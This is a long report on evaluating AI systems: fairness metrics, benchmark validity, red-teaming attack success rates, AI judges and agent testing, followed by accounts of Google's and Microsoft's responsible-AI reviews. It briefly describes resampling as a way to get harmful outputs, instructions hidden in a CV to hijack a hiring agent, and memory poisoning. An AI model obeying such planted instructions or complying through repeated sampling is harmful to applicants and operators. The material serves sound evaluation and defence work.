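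That second measure is poorly suited to a review because it measures trust rather than trustworthiness, so a fluent but wrong explanation could raise the score. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by scoring what the makers of large models publish. It found almost no disclosure about the models' effects on the people and markets downstream. However, it measures how open a company is, not whether a rejected applicant can find out why the system rejected them.

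### Four ways to compare two groups

Most fairness metrics compare groups, and four of the most common come from counting whom the system accepts:

- The *selection rate* is the share of all applicants whom the system accepts.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified applicants whom it accepts.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts.
- *Precision* is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified.

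The nine-tenths criterion for the job ranking compares true positive rates, since it looks only at qualified women and men.

Suppose an employer uses a version of the system that accepts or rejects people outright. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the system accepts 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones.

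| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 89% (40 of 45) | 67% (16 of 24) |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted in either group, so the system is fair by that standard. But group B's selection rate is 0.53 times group A's, far below four fifths, an American rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. One in three people accepted from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A, which may lead the employer to doubt everyone from group B.

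### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict follows from the definitions. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

selection rate = FPR + *p* · (TPR − FPR),

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) · (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In the example, the true positive rate is eight times the false positive rate in both groups. Group A has equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, so the system accepts eight qualified people for every unqualified one. Group B has four unqualified applicants for every qualified one, so the system accepts only two qualified people for every unqualified one.

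Suppose *p* differs between the groups but both error rates are equal. If the system accepts any qualified people, its precision can be equal across the groups only if it never accepts an unqualified person. Its selection rates can be equal only if it accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. Even a perfect system would select 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.4, which is further below four fifths than the flawed system's ratio.

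The employer can still choose which measure to equalise. It could equalise selection rates by accepting 45 people from group B. At least 25 of them would be unqualified, because the group has only 20 qualified applicants, so precision would drop to at most 44 percent (20 of 45), half that of group A. If the employer could tell qualified from unqualified applicants, it could instead equalise precision by keeping the 16 qualified people from group B and accepting only two unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B.

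Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed this conflict for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had cited differences in error rates as evidence that one such tool, COMPAS, was racially biased. Chouldechova showed that a tool without predictive bias produces these differences when it is used on groups that reoffend at different rates. The 2017 version of the paper tests the argument on ProPublica's data about Black and white defendants in Broward County who received scores in 2013 and 2014.

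However, Chouldechova also showed that the unequal error rates can put one group at a disadvantage if courts punish people with high scores more severely. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result: for scores that express a probability, calibration conflicts with balancing the errors between groups. Such a score is *calibrated* if, for example, 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group go on to reoffend. A system that only answers yes or no can still have equal error rates, as in the hiring example.

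A reviewer therefore has to decide whose complaint matters most. The true positive rate seems the best choice when the main harm is rejecting qualified applicants and the reviewer trusts the data on who is qualified. If those data come from employers who used to overlook good candidates in group B, the selection rate may be more informative because it does not depend on who was labelled qualified.

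Other metrics apply to individuals, such as whether an application moves down the list when a tester changes only the applicant's sex. Lee and Floridi found none of the existing fairness metrics suitable for mortgage lending and made their own. McCormack and Bendechache found that many researchers did not explain their choice of metric or show that they had considered others. Software can calculate all of these metrics in seconds, which makes it easy to report the most flattering one.

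### Benchmarks for generative AI

A tester who knows which applicants are qualified can count a ranking system's errors. The errors of a chatbot that answers applicants' questions are harder to count, because people can ask it anything and many different answers could be acceptable. Developers often use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. They also use *red teaming*, in which people or other AI models try to make the system behave badly.

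Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that testers should distinguish a broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. In their view, AI researchers tend to go straight from the concept to the instrument. The job-ranking company would have done this if it had calculated a ratio without first deciding what "equally qualified" meant.

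The published benchmarks partly support this complaint. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, a buyer cannot tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Most papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested, including those of harmlessness. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

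Researchers can check a benchmark by comparing its results with those of others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and the results should distinguish that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). If two tests of mathematical reasoning rank the same models in unrelated orders, at least one probably measures something else, or they define mathematical reasoning differently.

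Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely distinguished between models or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among those for bias, for detecting unsafe content and for refusing harmful requests, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A good score on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on another.

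Two sound benchmarks could rank models differently because they test different kinds of bias, so disagreement alone does not show that the benchmarks are bad. The effect of the format is stronger evidence of a problem. When Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. Results for gender bias and racial bias on a single benchmark also agreed more closely than results for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

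Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, can reflect a model's reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Developers could therefore improve this score by making a model better at reasoning, without reducing its bias. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but companies report accuracy more often, and accuracy is often the only bias result they give when they release a model.

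### What an attack success rate measures

Red teamers often summarise their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that they got the system to comply with. Microsoft acknowledges in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of AI models as judges. The paper on red teaming is *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

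An attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests, compared with 31 percent for an older method. But they made 392 attempts at each request with their own method and judged the most promising response, while they judged only one final response from the older method, so the comparison does not show that the new attack is better. If each attempt at a request has a one percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

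Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often requests succeed through repetition alone. They gave 160 supposedly harmful requests to the model Llama 2 without using any attack, and took 50 responses to each at a setting that made the responses very random. By their count, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88 percent on this model, but many of the more elaborate ones scored below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

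Another problem was that some of the requests did not clearly break the providers' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the rules do not forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that helps with the other requests looks unsafe on this test even if it is behaving properly.

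Errors in judging the responses can also make two equally safe systems look different. If α is the true share of successful attacks, and TPR and FPR are now the judge's rates of correctly and wrongly declaring success, the expected result is

attack success rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose that half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. On the first system, it recognises 76 percent of the successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of the failures as successes, which gives a measured attack success rate of 46 percent. On the second, these figures are 90 and 30 percent, which gives a measured rate of 60 percent. A company that published only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and type of attack. They cite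 a case in which judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Red teaming is still useful. If a tester gets a chatbot to reveal another applicant's address, the company has found a real flaw, whatever the attack's success rate. The rate matters when the company wants to claim that its new version is safer than the old one.

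### AI models as judges

Companies use AI judges because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses. To check a judge, they usually have people rate a sample, reduce the ratings of each response to a single correct rating and count how often the judge agrees. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this check can go wrong when more than one rating is reasonable.

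Suppose ten people judge whether a rejection letter is condescending. Four say yes and six say no, but three of the six would also have accepted yes. A judge that answers yes counts as wrong because the majority said no, even though seven of the ten people would have accepted its answer.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The raters had not said which other answers they would have accepted, so the researchers had to make assumptions. When they assumed that 20 percent or fewer of the people who had not called a comment toxic would also have accepted "toxic", the usual check picked the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. When they assumed 30 percent, the check still picked Sonnet, although Mistral Small would have made the same filtering decision as the raters on 84 percent of comments and Sonnet on only 55 percent. Guerdan and colleagues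 report a loss of up to 34 percent from the usual approach.

Those models are now old, but a stronger judge does not fix a problem in the human ratings. The ratings can be improved fairly cheaply. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped considerably. Adding a "maybe" option, with clear instructions on when to use it, made one rating per item about as useful as three without that option.

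### Systems with tools and memory

Agentic AI carries out a task in several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Suppose the job-ranking company builds an agent that reads applications, looks up employers online, remembers what each recruiter prefers and sends the invitations. Testing only the underlying language model would miss much of what could go wrong. For instance, an applicant could hide an instruction to the agent in a CV, or a false note in the agent's memory could affect every later ranking.

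Microsoft says risks of this kind depend on how developers combine models and tools, what permissions they grant, and how actions build on one another. Its tests examine the final outcome and the individual steps, including whether the agent kept to its task, chose the right tool and called it correctly. It has released ASSERT, an open-source framework that turns a written description of how an agent should behave into repeatable tests. Microsoft's red team has worked on memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a system to remember false information.

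Checking only the outcome or only the steps can mislead. An agent might invite the right people after looking through medical records it had no reason to open, or make every tool call correctly and still invite the wrong people. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only 82 percent of the time.

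A test that starts an agent with an empty memory cannot detect a problem that builds up over weeks of use. Testers need to run long sequences of tasks, plant false information early and check what the agent does with it later. They also need to repeat the tests when someone gives the agent a new tool or wider permissions, even if the model stays the same.

### What a reviewer may conclude from a pass

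Passing a test supports a claim about a particular version of a system, on the inputs and metric the testers chose. How well it supports a broader claim depends partly on the size of the test. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). At 200,000 similar attempts a day, that rate would mean up to 600 successful attacks a day. This calculation also assumes that the 1,000 attacks were a random sample of those the system will face, but real attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

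For the job ranking, a large enough test could justify saying that, among past applicants who met the recruiters' definition of qualified, women reached the top 40 at at least 90% of the rate for men. It would not justify calling the system fair, because the reviewer would still not know how it treats disabled applicants, about whom the company has no data, or whether it would do as well for a new customer in another industry.

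Passing one requirement cannot substitute for passing another, however the company combines the scores. Before approving the system, the reviewer would still need to find out whether a rejected applicant can reach someone with the authority to change the decision. The quickest way is probably to file an appeal and check who responds.

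## Google's own account of its reviews, 2018 to 2026

Google has described its reviews since December 2018 in blog posts and in progress reports that it publishes about once a year. These posts and reports explain how its reviewers reasoned in about a dozen cases, but Google chose the cases, and outsiders cannot compare them with the ones it left out.

### Project Maven and the principles of June 2018

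Google's principles followed a dispute with its staff. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a US military programme. AI Business (2018) reported that more than 3,000 employees signed an open letter against this work in April 2018. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) added that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (CBS News) reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai published the principles days later.

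Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research, its products and its business decisions. There were seven. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe and well tested, remain accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. Google also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

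- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance technologies that break internationally accepted norms
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with international law and human rights, as widely understood

The ban on weapons came closest to a criterion, because a reviewer can often tell whether a product is a weapon. The ban on overall harm was weak because it let Google proceed with a risky technology if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

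The list may not even have ruled out Project Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage is not a weapon, and whether it directly helps someone injure people depends on how the drone's operators use the results.

Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the principles came without a process. Crawford asked who would decide whether a tool was beneficial, and how. Crawford said there was "no real accountability" without verification, an internal way to appeal or independent review. The digital rights group EFF was more favorable and recommended that other companies consider similar guidelines. But EFF's *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018) also warned that the public would have to rely on Google's "internal, secret processes". It added that nobody had settled how international law applies to many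 uses of AI, so a promise to follow accepted norms did not answer the harder questions.

### How a review runs

Six months later, in December 2018, Google answered part of Crawford's objection by announcing a review structure with three groups. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

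Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, and Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describe the steps of a review:

1. *Intake.* Any employee can ask for a review. Reviewers also look through planned products, research papers and customer deals for risky projects that nobody has submitted. They then pick out the principles that matter for the project.
2. *Analysis.* Reviewers consider the scale of the possible benefits and harms, and consult colleagues who specialise in privacy, security or fairness. They also look for similar cases that Google has already decided, which the summary compares to case law.
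3. *Adjustment.* Reviewers recommend tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and suggest ways to reduce the risks. They may consult outsiders, such as human rights experts. The project team then changes its plans.
4. *Decision.* Reviewers decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the question is difficult and affects several products, the executives decide. The decision can become a precedent for later reviews.

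If Google had built the job-ranking system, its reviewers would probably have recommended the comparison of women and men as a test at the third step. Neither document gives a threshold such as nine tenths, so the reviewers would have had to find one in an earlier case or choose it themselves.

By 2021 some parts of the company had their own committees. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes two in its cloud business, one for products and one for custom deals. The committee for custom deals had four senior executives, who all had to agree. If they could not, the case went to the executive council, by then called the Advanced Technology Review Council.

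This answers Crawford's question about who decides. The review was not independent, however, because the people at the highest level of review were product, research and business executives at Google, which wanted to sell the product. Google had also planned an external advisory group, but dropped it in 2019 soon after announcing its members.

In 2022 the central team adopted a new framework for judging risk. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, reviewers multiply the size of a harm by how likely and how frequent it is. The result depends mostly on how they rate the size of each harm. For example, if they rate a wrongly rejected job applicant at 10 and a recruiter confused by the screen at 1, then wrongly rejecting 200 applicants a year is as serious as confusing 2,000 recruiters. If they rate a wrongful rejection at 50 instead, the rejections are five times as serious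 as the confusion.

Reviewers also had to consider the harm of *not* launching, for example if a tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease never reaches patients. This is fair, but it lets a product team with optimistic forecasts claim a benefit to weigh against almost any risk. The bans on weapons and some kinds of surveillance limited this because, as with the floors in a scoring rule, no benefit was large enough to make up for breaking them.

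### Facial recognition and the use of precedents

Google carried out more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most projects were in line with the principles. Google changed some of the others. For research on recognising speech from video, for example, it spelled out the benefits for people with disabilities and the limits of the model. It held back a small number of projects and named one of them, a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own software to identify anyone whose picture they had.

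Reviewers in the cloud business proposed holding the service back until Google had worked through "important technology and policy questions", and the executive council agreed. The council also advised the team to look for narrower products, and Google used that advice in later cases.

One was a tool that recognises celebrities, so that media companies can search their film archives. Google commissioned the non-profit BSR to assess the tool's effects on human rights, and BSR warned that customers could misuse it for surveillance. The product team then defined "celebrity" narrowly, sold the tool only to customers it had vetted, and let celebrities opt out. Customers cannot add faces to the list of celebrities, even for private use. Another was Face Match, which lets a home device recognise members of the household. Google left it off by default, tested it for bias by gender and skin tone,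 and designed it so that, after setup, the device matches faces itself without sending images to Google.

This resembles case law in that the reviewers kept the original objection, that a customer could identify strangers, and approved products that made this difficult. But courts publish their judgments, so anyone can check whether a judge has treated similar cases alike. Google publishes only the examples from its library of cases that appear in its reports.

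Precedents sometimes became general policies. In the first year, reviewers considered a research paper on a system that could learn to imitate a voice from little data. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* explains that such a system could help people who had lost their voices, but could also help impostors. The reviewers let the researchers publish the paper, partly because listeners could still tell the imitations from real voices, but Google did not release the code or the models. After several similar cases, the executive council made this the company-wide rule for text-to-speech. In 2020, Google reached the same compromise over a paper on fooling deepfake detectors, and the researchers published it without their model.

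The strongest evidence that reviews led Google to turn down business comes from its work on credit. In 2019 the cloud product committee considered tools that assess creditworthiness and concluded that, with the data and technology of the time, they could disadvantage people because of their gender or race. It confirmed this conclusion in mid-2020. The deal committee then turned down many customer requests for custom systems. Google eventually paused all custom work on creditworthiness in its cloud business until it could reduce the risks, and the pause was still in force when it published its 2021 report.

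Some refusals were temporary. In 2022 Google decided not to release Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Google's tests suggested that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. At first even Google's testers could not use it to make pictures of people, and they complained, especially since other companies' models allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, showed that existing software could detect the photorealistic ones, and allowed only pictures of people that did not look like photographs.

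A year later, reviewers weighed the risk of deepfakes from photorealistic images against the benefits for small businesses and artists. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that they agreed to make the technology available with filters and strict testing. Google's account does not give the results of a second test for the stereotypes that had held Imagen back, so readers cannot tell how much the product had improved or how much more willing the reviewers had become to accept the risk.

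### What the progress reports count

Google's reports give some idea of how many reviews took place, and they record several changes in who carried them out.

| Published | Reviews, as given with the description of the process | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | More than 100 in six months | Three review groups |
| 2019 | "Hundreds" in the first year | No external advisory council after all |
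| 2020 | "Hundreds" since the previous report | Separate cloud committees for products and for deals |
| 2021 | No number | Executive council requires a full review before any large language model launches |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" | Central team moves to the compliance office; new risk framework |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Reviews of all generative AI projects |
| February 2025 | No number | New principles; requirements for models and for applications |
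| February 2026 | No number | Separate routes for models and for applications |

Google wrote that the 2023 figure was more than double the 2022 figure. If it was only just over 500, Google did at most about 250 reviews in 2022. These figures count reviews rather than products, and LaMDA, an early chatbot model, had gone through 11 reviews by the end of 2022.

Google's accounts of the process do not give the number of refusals in any year. In 2022 Google wrote that it approved the majority of projects for launch if the teams followed the reviewers' suggestions, which could mean anything from 51 to 99 percent. The accounts also omit how many projects went to the executives, how often the executives disagreed with the reviewers, and how many teams made the changes they had promised. Google does not give the number of AI projects that launched without a review, so the 500 reviews of 2023 could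 have covered nearly all of the risky projects or a small part of them.

A count of refusals would be hard to interpret by itself. Few refusals could mean that the reviewers were weak, or that teams had learned not to propose things the reviewers would reject. The number of projects that changed because of a review, and the test results before and after, would be more useful. Google could publish such totals without revealing anything about a particular product.

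Google split up the central Responsible Innovation team, which was behind these reviews, soon after the team's busiest year. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarises reporting by the magazine *WIRED*, reports that the team lost its leader in early 2024 and that Google began to restructure it. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* adds that 90 percent of its members moved to the trust and safety department. In *Building for our AI future*, Google presented the reorganisation as an improvement that made responsibilities clearer. It also moved other responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to bring them closer to the people who build the models.

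### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven principles and four bans with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The 2023 report had already said that the list of bans "may evolve". The table compares the 2018 text with the new version, *AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Likely benefits must "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Likely benefits must "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
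| Bias | A principle of its own, which names race, gender, income and other characteristics | One of several aims of design and testing |
| People affected by a system | Opportunities for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" | Human oversight and "feedback mechanisms" |
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
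| Human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence to "align with" those principles, with users' goals and with social responsibility |

Most public criticism concerned weapons and surveillance, but the loss of explanations and appeals would matter more to a rejected job applicant. Under the old text, a reviewer could have asked where the applicant can appeal, whereas the new text requires only some way to give feedback.

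Google gave several reasons for the change in *Responsible AI*, the post that announced it. AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could now follow. Google also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies that share their values should help to create AI that "supports national security". It promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to keep weighing benefits against risks in each case. Its product policies and terms of use would still prohibit some uses, such as illegal ones.

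Critics thought this left too little. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) pointed out that Google had made the old promises in response to the outcry over Project Maven. Human Rights Watch, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, called the shift from refusing to build AI for weapons to supporting national security "stark". Computer Weekly asked Google whether it would place any limits on how customers could use its AI, and got no reply. Computer Weekly also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had loosened their own rules in 2024 to let American defence and intelligence agencies use their systems.

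Google is partly right about general-purpose technology. A ban that depends on a product's main purpose is hard to apply to a language model, which a soldier can use to write a letter or to choose a target. That difficulty is a reason to rewrite the ban, for instance by listing forbidden uses, but it does not explain why Google deleted it. The argument about democracies explains why the company wanted to do more national security work, but that is separate from whether the old rule was workable.

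The revision removed the absolute prohibitions but still had reviewers weigh benefits against risks. In January 2025, a reviewer would have had to reject software that selects targets for drones, however large its benefits. In March, the reviewer could have approved the same software after weighing its benefits for national security against its risks. Both decisions would have followed Google's principles, so a statement that a project complies with them means little without a date.

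The change also weakened some precedents. In 2022 Google tried out guidelines for surveillance, under which reviewers were to examine the end use, the user and the possible safeguards, and to ask whether the surveillance was legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Reviewers could still use them, but the ban that the guidelines interpreted no longer exists.

Criteria need revision from time to time, and Google announced this revision and gave its reasons. But the company can relax a rule just when the rule becomes expensive to follow. Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) therefore called on Google to restore its commitments and on governments to pass binding rules. Legislators can change those rules too, but a company cannot change them on its own.

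### Launch reviews in 2026

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published in the same month as the new principles, describes how the company reviews AI systems before and after launch. Models and applications have to meet separate requirements. For example, an application that generates images or audio must mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Executives review the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch, and staff check for problems afterwards.

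According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications that use those models go through central expert risk reviews and, in some cases, a forum for that type of application. The AGI Futures Council considers the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). Its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and it makes recommendations to both, so it is less directly involved in individual launches than the old executive council was.

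For the most severe risks, the criteria are now more specific than the 2018 principles. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or manipulating people, beyond which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google published a report on how it had tested its model Gemini 3 against these thresholds and why it judged the model safe to release. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside companies, which partly provides the independent review that Crawford and EFF had asked for. The principles themselves have become less specific. Pichai had called them concrete, while Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, describe them as "north star standards".

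The 2026 report also counts more than 350 exercises by Google's content red team in 2025, covering text, sound, images, video and AI agents. This shows that the team did a lot of testing. To judge whether the testing made a difference, a reader would need to know how many serious flaws the team found and whether Google delayed any launch to fix them.

Apart from the AGI Futures Council, every forum that Google lists in its 2026 report reviews launches of models or applications. In 2021, Google also described a committee of four executives who approved custom deals with customers. Such a committee may still exist, but its absence from the 2026 list matters because the 2018 protest was about a contract, as were those of 2026. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a director had resigned over new AI contracts with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left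 Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the Pentagon deal as a researcher at the company and recounts that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed". At most, that is true of their wording since February 2025. In October, Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relayed a BBC report that more DeepMind staff had left over military uses.

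The 2018 bans might not have stopped these contracts, because Google had always allowed itself some military work and a general-purpose model is not designed as a weapon. But a reviewer would at least have had to explain why the weapons ban did not apply.

In August 2026, Google was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access to the work it has to check. In 2024, Google had given closeness to the people who build the models as a reason for moving such teams into DeepMind.

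## Microsoft's own account of its reviews, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has published mostly the rules for its reviews and much less about what its reviewers decided, whereas Google has published mostly cases. In 2022 Microsoft released its internal requirements for AI products and the accompanying form, so outsiders can apply them to a product such as the job-ranking system.

### From six principles to 17 goals

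Microsoft drafted its AI principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's web page *Principles and approach* states each in a single sentence, such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly."

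The Responsible AI Standard turns these sentences into instructions for product teams. Microsoft wrote a first version in 2019 but, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, concluded that it was vague. More than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers and designers, wrote the second version, which Microsoft (2022) released as the *Responsible AI Standard, v2*. It divides the six principles into 17 goals. In the post that announced it, Microsoft (2022) gave the example of accountability, whose goals include impact assessment, data governance and human oversight. Each goal consists of requirements, or steps that a team must take, and Microsoft lists tools that help with some of them.

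The three goals for reliability and safety are detailed, with requirements on error rates, fallback plans and monitoring. The three goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness are only one sentence each and refer teams to other company policies.

To comply with the second version, Microsoft stopped its face recognition service from estimating people's age, gender or emotions, though existing customers could use these features until June 2023. IAPP's *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI* (2022) also covered the change. New customers had to apply for access to the face recognition and text-to-speech services.

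One of the 17 goals helps to explain the decision about emotions. It requires teams to document how well a model's output represents what it is meant to represent. Microsoft's guidance gives smiling as an example of a poor match for emotion, because a smile is visible and an emotion is internal. The withdrawal is good evidence that the Standard affected products, since customers could see the features disappear. It is weaker evidence about what reviews of individual products achieve, because it came with a new set of rules.

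### One goal, requirement by requirement

Goal F2 applies to systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, so it covers the job-ranking system. The table paraphrases the goal's nine requirements and gives invented answers.

| Requirement | What the job-ranking team might write |
|---|---|
| F2.1: name the groups at risk, by single characteristics and by combinations | Women, ethnic minorities, disabled applicants, women over 50 |
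| F2.2: check how well the data include these groups, and collect more to close gaps | No data on disability; ask for volunteers |
| F2.3: choose the metrics, the test data and any components to test separately | Shares of women and men who reach the top 40, in 5,000 past applications; test the CV reader separately |
| F2.4: set the largest acceptable difference between groups | The lower share must be at least nine tenths of the higher |
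| F2.5: run the test | The ratio is 0.84 |
| F2.6: reconsider the design to reduce the difference, and consult a lawyer about trade-offs | Retrained the system to ignore career gaps; the ratio is now 0.88 |
| F2.7: record any factors that justify the remaining difference | A smaller share of the women had a licence that some posts require |
| F2.8: record the results and decide how often to repeat the test | Every six months |
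| F2.9: tell customers about the remaining difference and the factors behind it | A paragraph in the product's documentation |

This gives a team much more guidance than a general question about whether it tested for bias. Microsoft even specifies the kind of measure to use, since F2.4 compares selection rates, the rates at which groups receive an opportunity. By contrast, the nine-tenths criterion used so far for the job ranking compares only qualified women and men.

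The difference can change the result. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a team that had set a limit of four fifths would fail this test, even though qualified applicants had the same chance in both groups. The team could then write under F2.7 that group B had fewer qualified applicants, but it would have to decide whether that justifies the gap or reflects earlier discrimination.

Microsoft lets the team decide how large a difference is acceptable. It calls these limits "Responsible Release Criteria", but F2 does not forbid releasing a system that misses them. The team has to try to reduce the difference, explain what remains and tell its customers. A team that misses its criteria for human oversight must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap until the team can close it. If it misses its criteria for reliability, it must reconsider what the system is for.

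Some flexibility is sensible, since an automatic block at four fifths would have stopped even a perfect system in that example. But the same flexibility also helps a team with a launch date justify release by citing a plausible factor for the difference. Publishing the remaining difference is probably the best safeguard, because customers can then ask about it.

### What a team writes before it builds anything

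The team has to fill in an impact assessment long before the test results come in. Microsoft (2022) published the blank form as the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*. The team first describes the system and its *intended uses*, stating who will use it, for what task and where.

For each use, it lists the people affected, the possible benefits and harms to each of them, and the demographic groups at risk. It also ticks one of five descriptions of the role of humans, from dealing with alerts to approving every result. Then it lists unsupported uses, known limitations, predictable failures, possible misuse and the data needed. Finally, it matches each harm with a goal in the Standard and writes down how it plans to reduce that harm.

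In an accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) works through the form using an invented system as the example. The system predicts how long surgical patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The imaginary team realises that patients with low incomes may have gone home early in the past for financial reasons. The system might therefore predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill.

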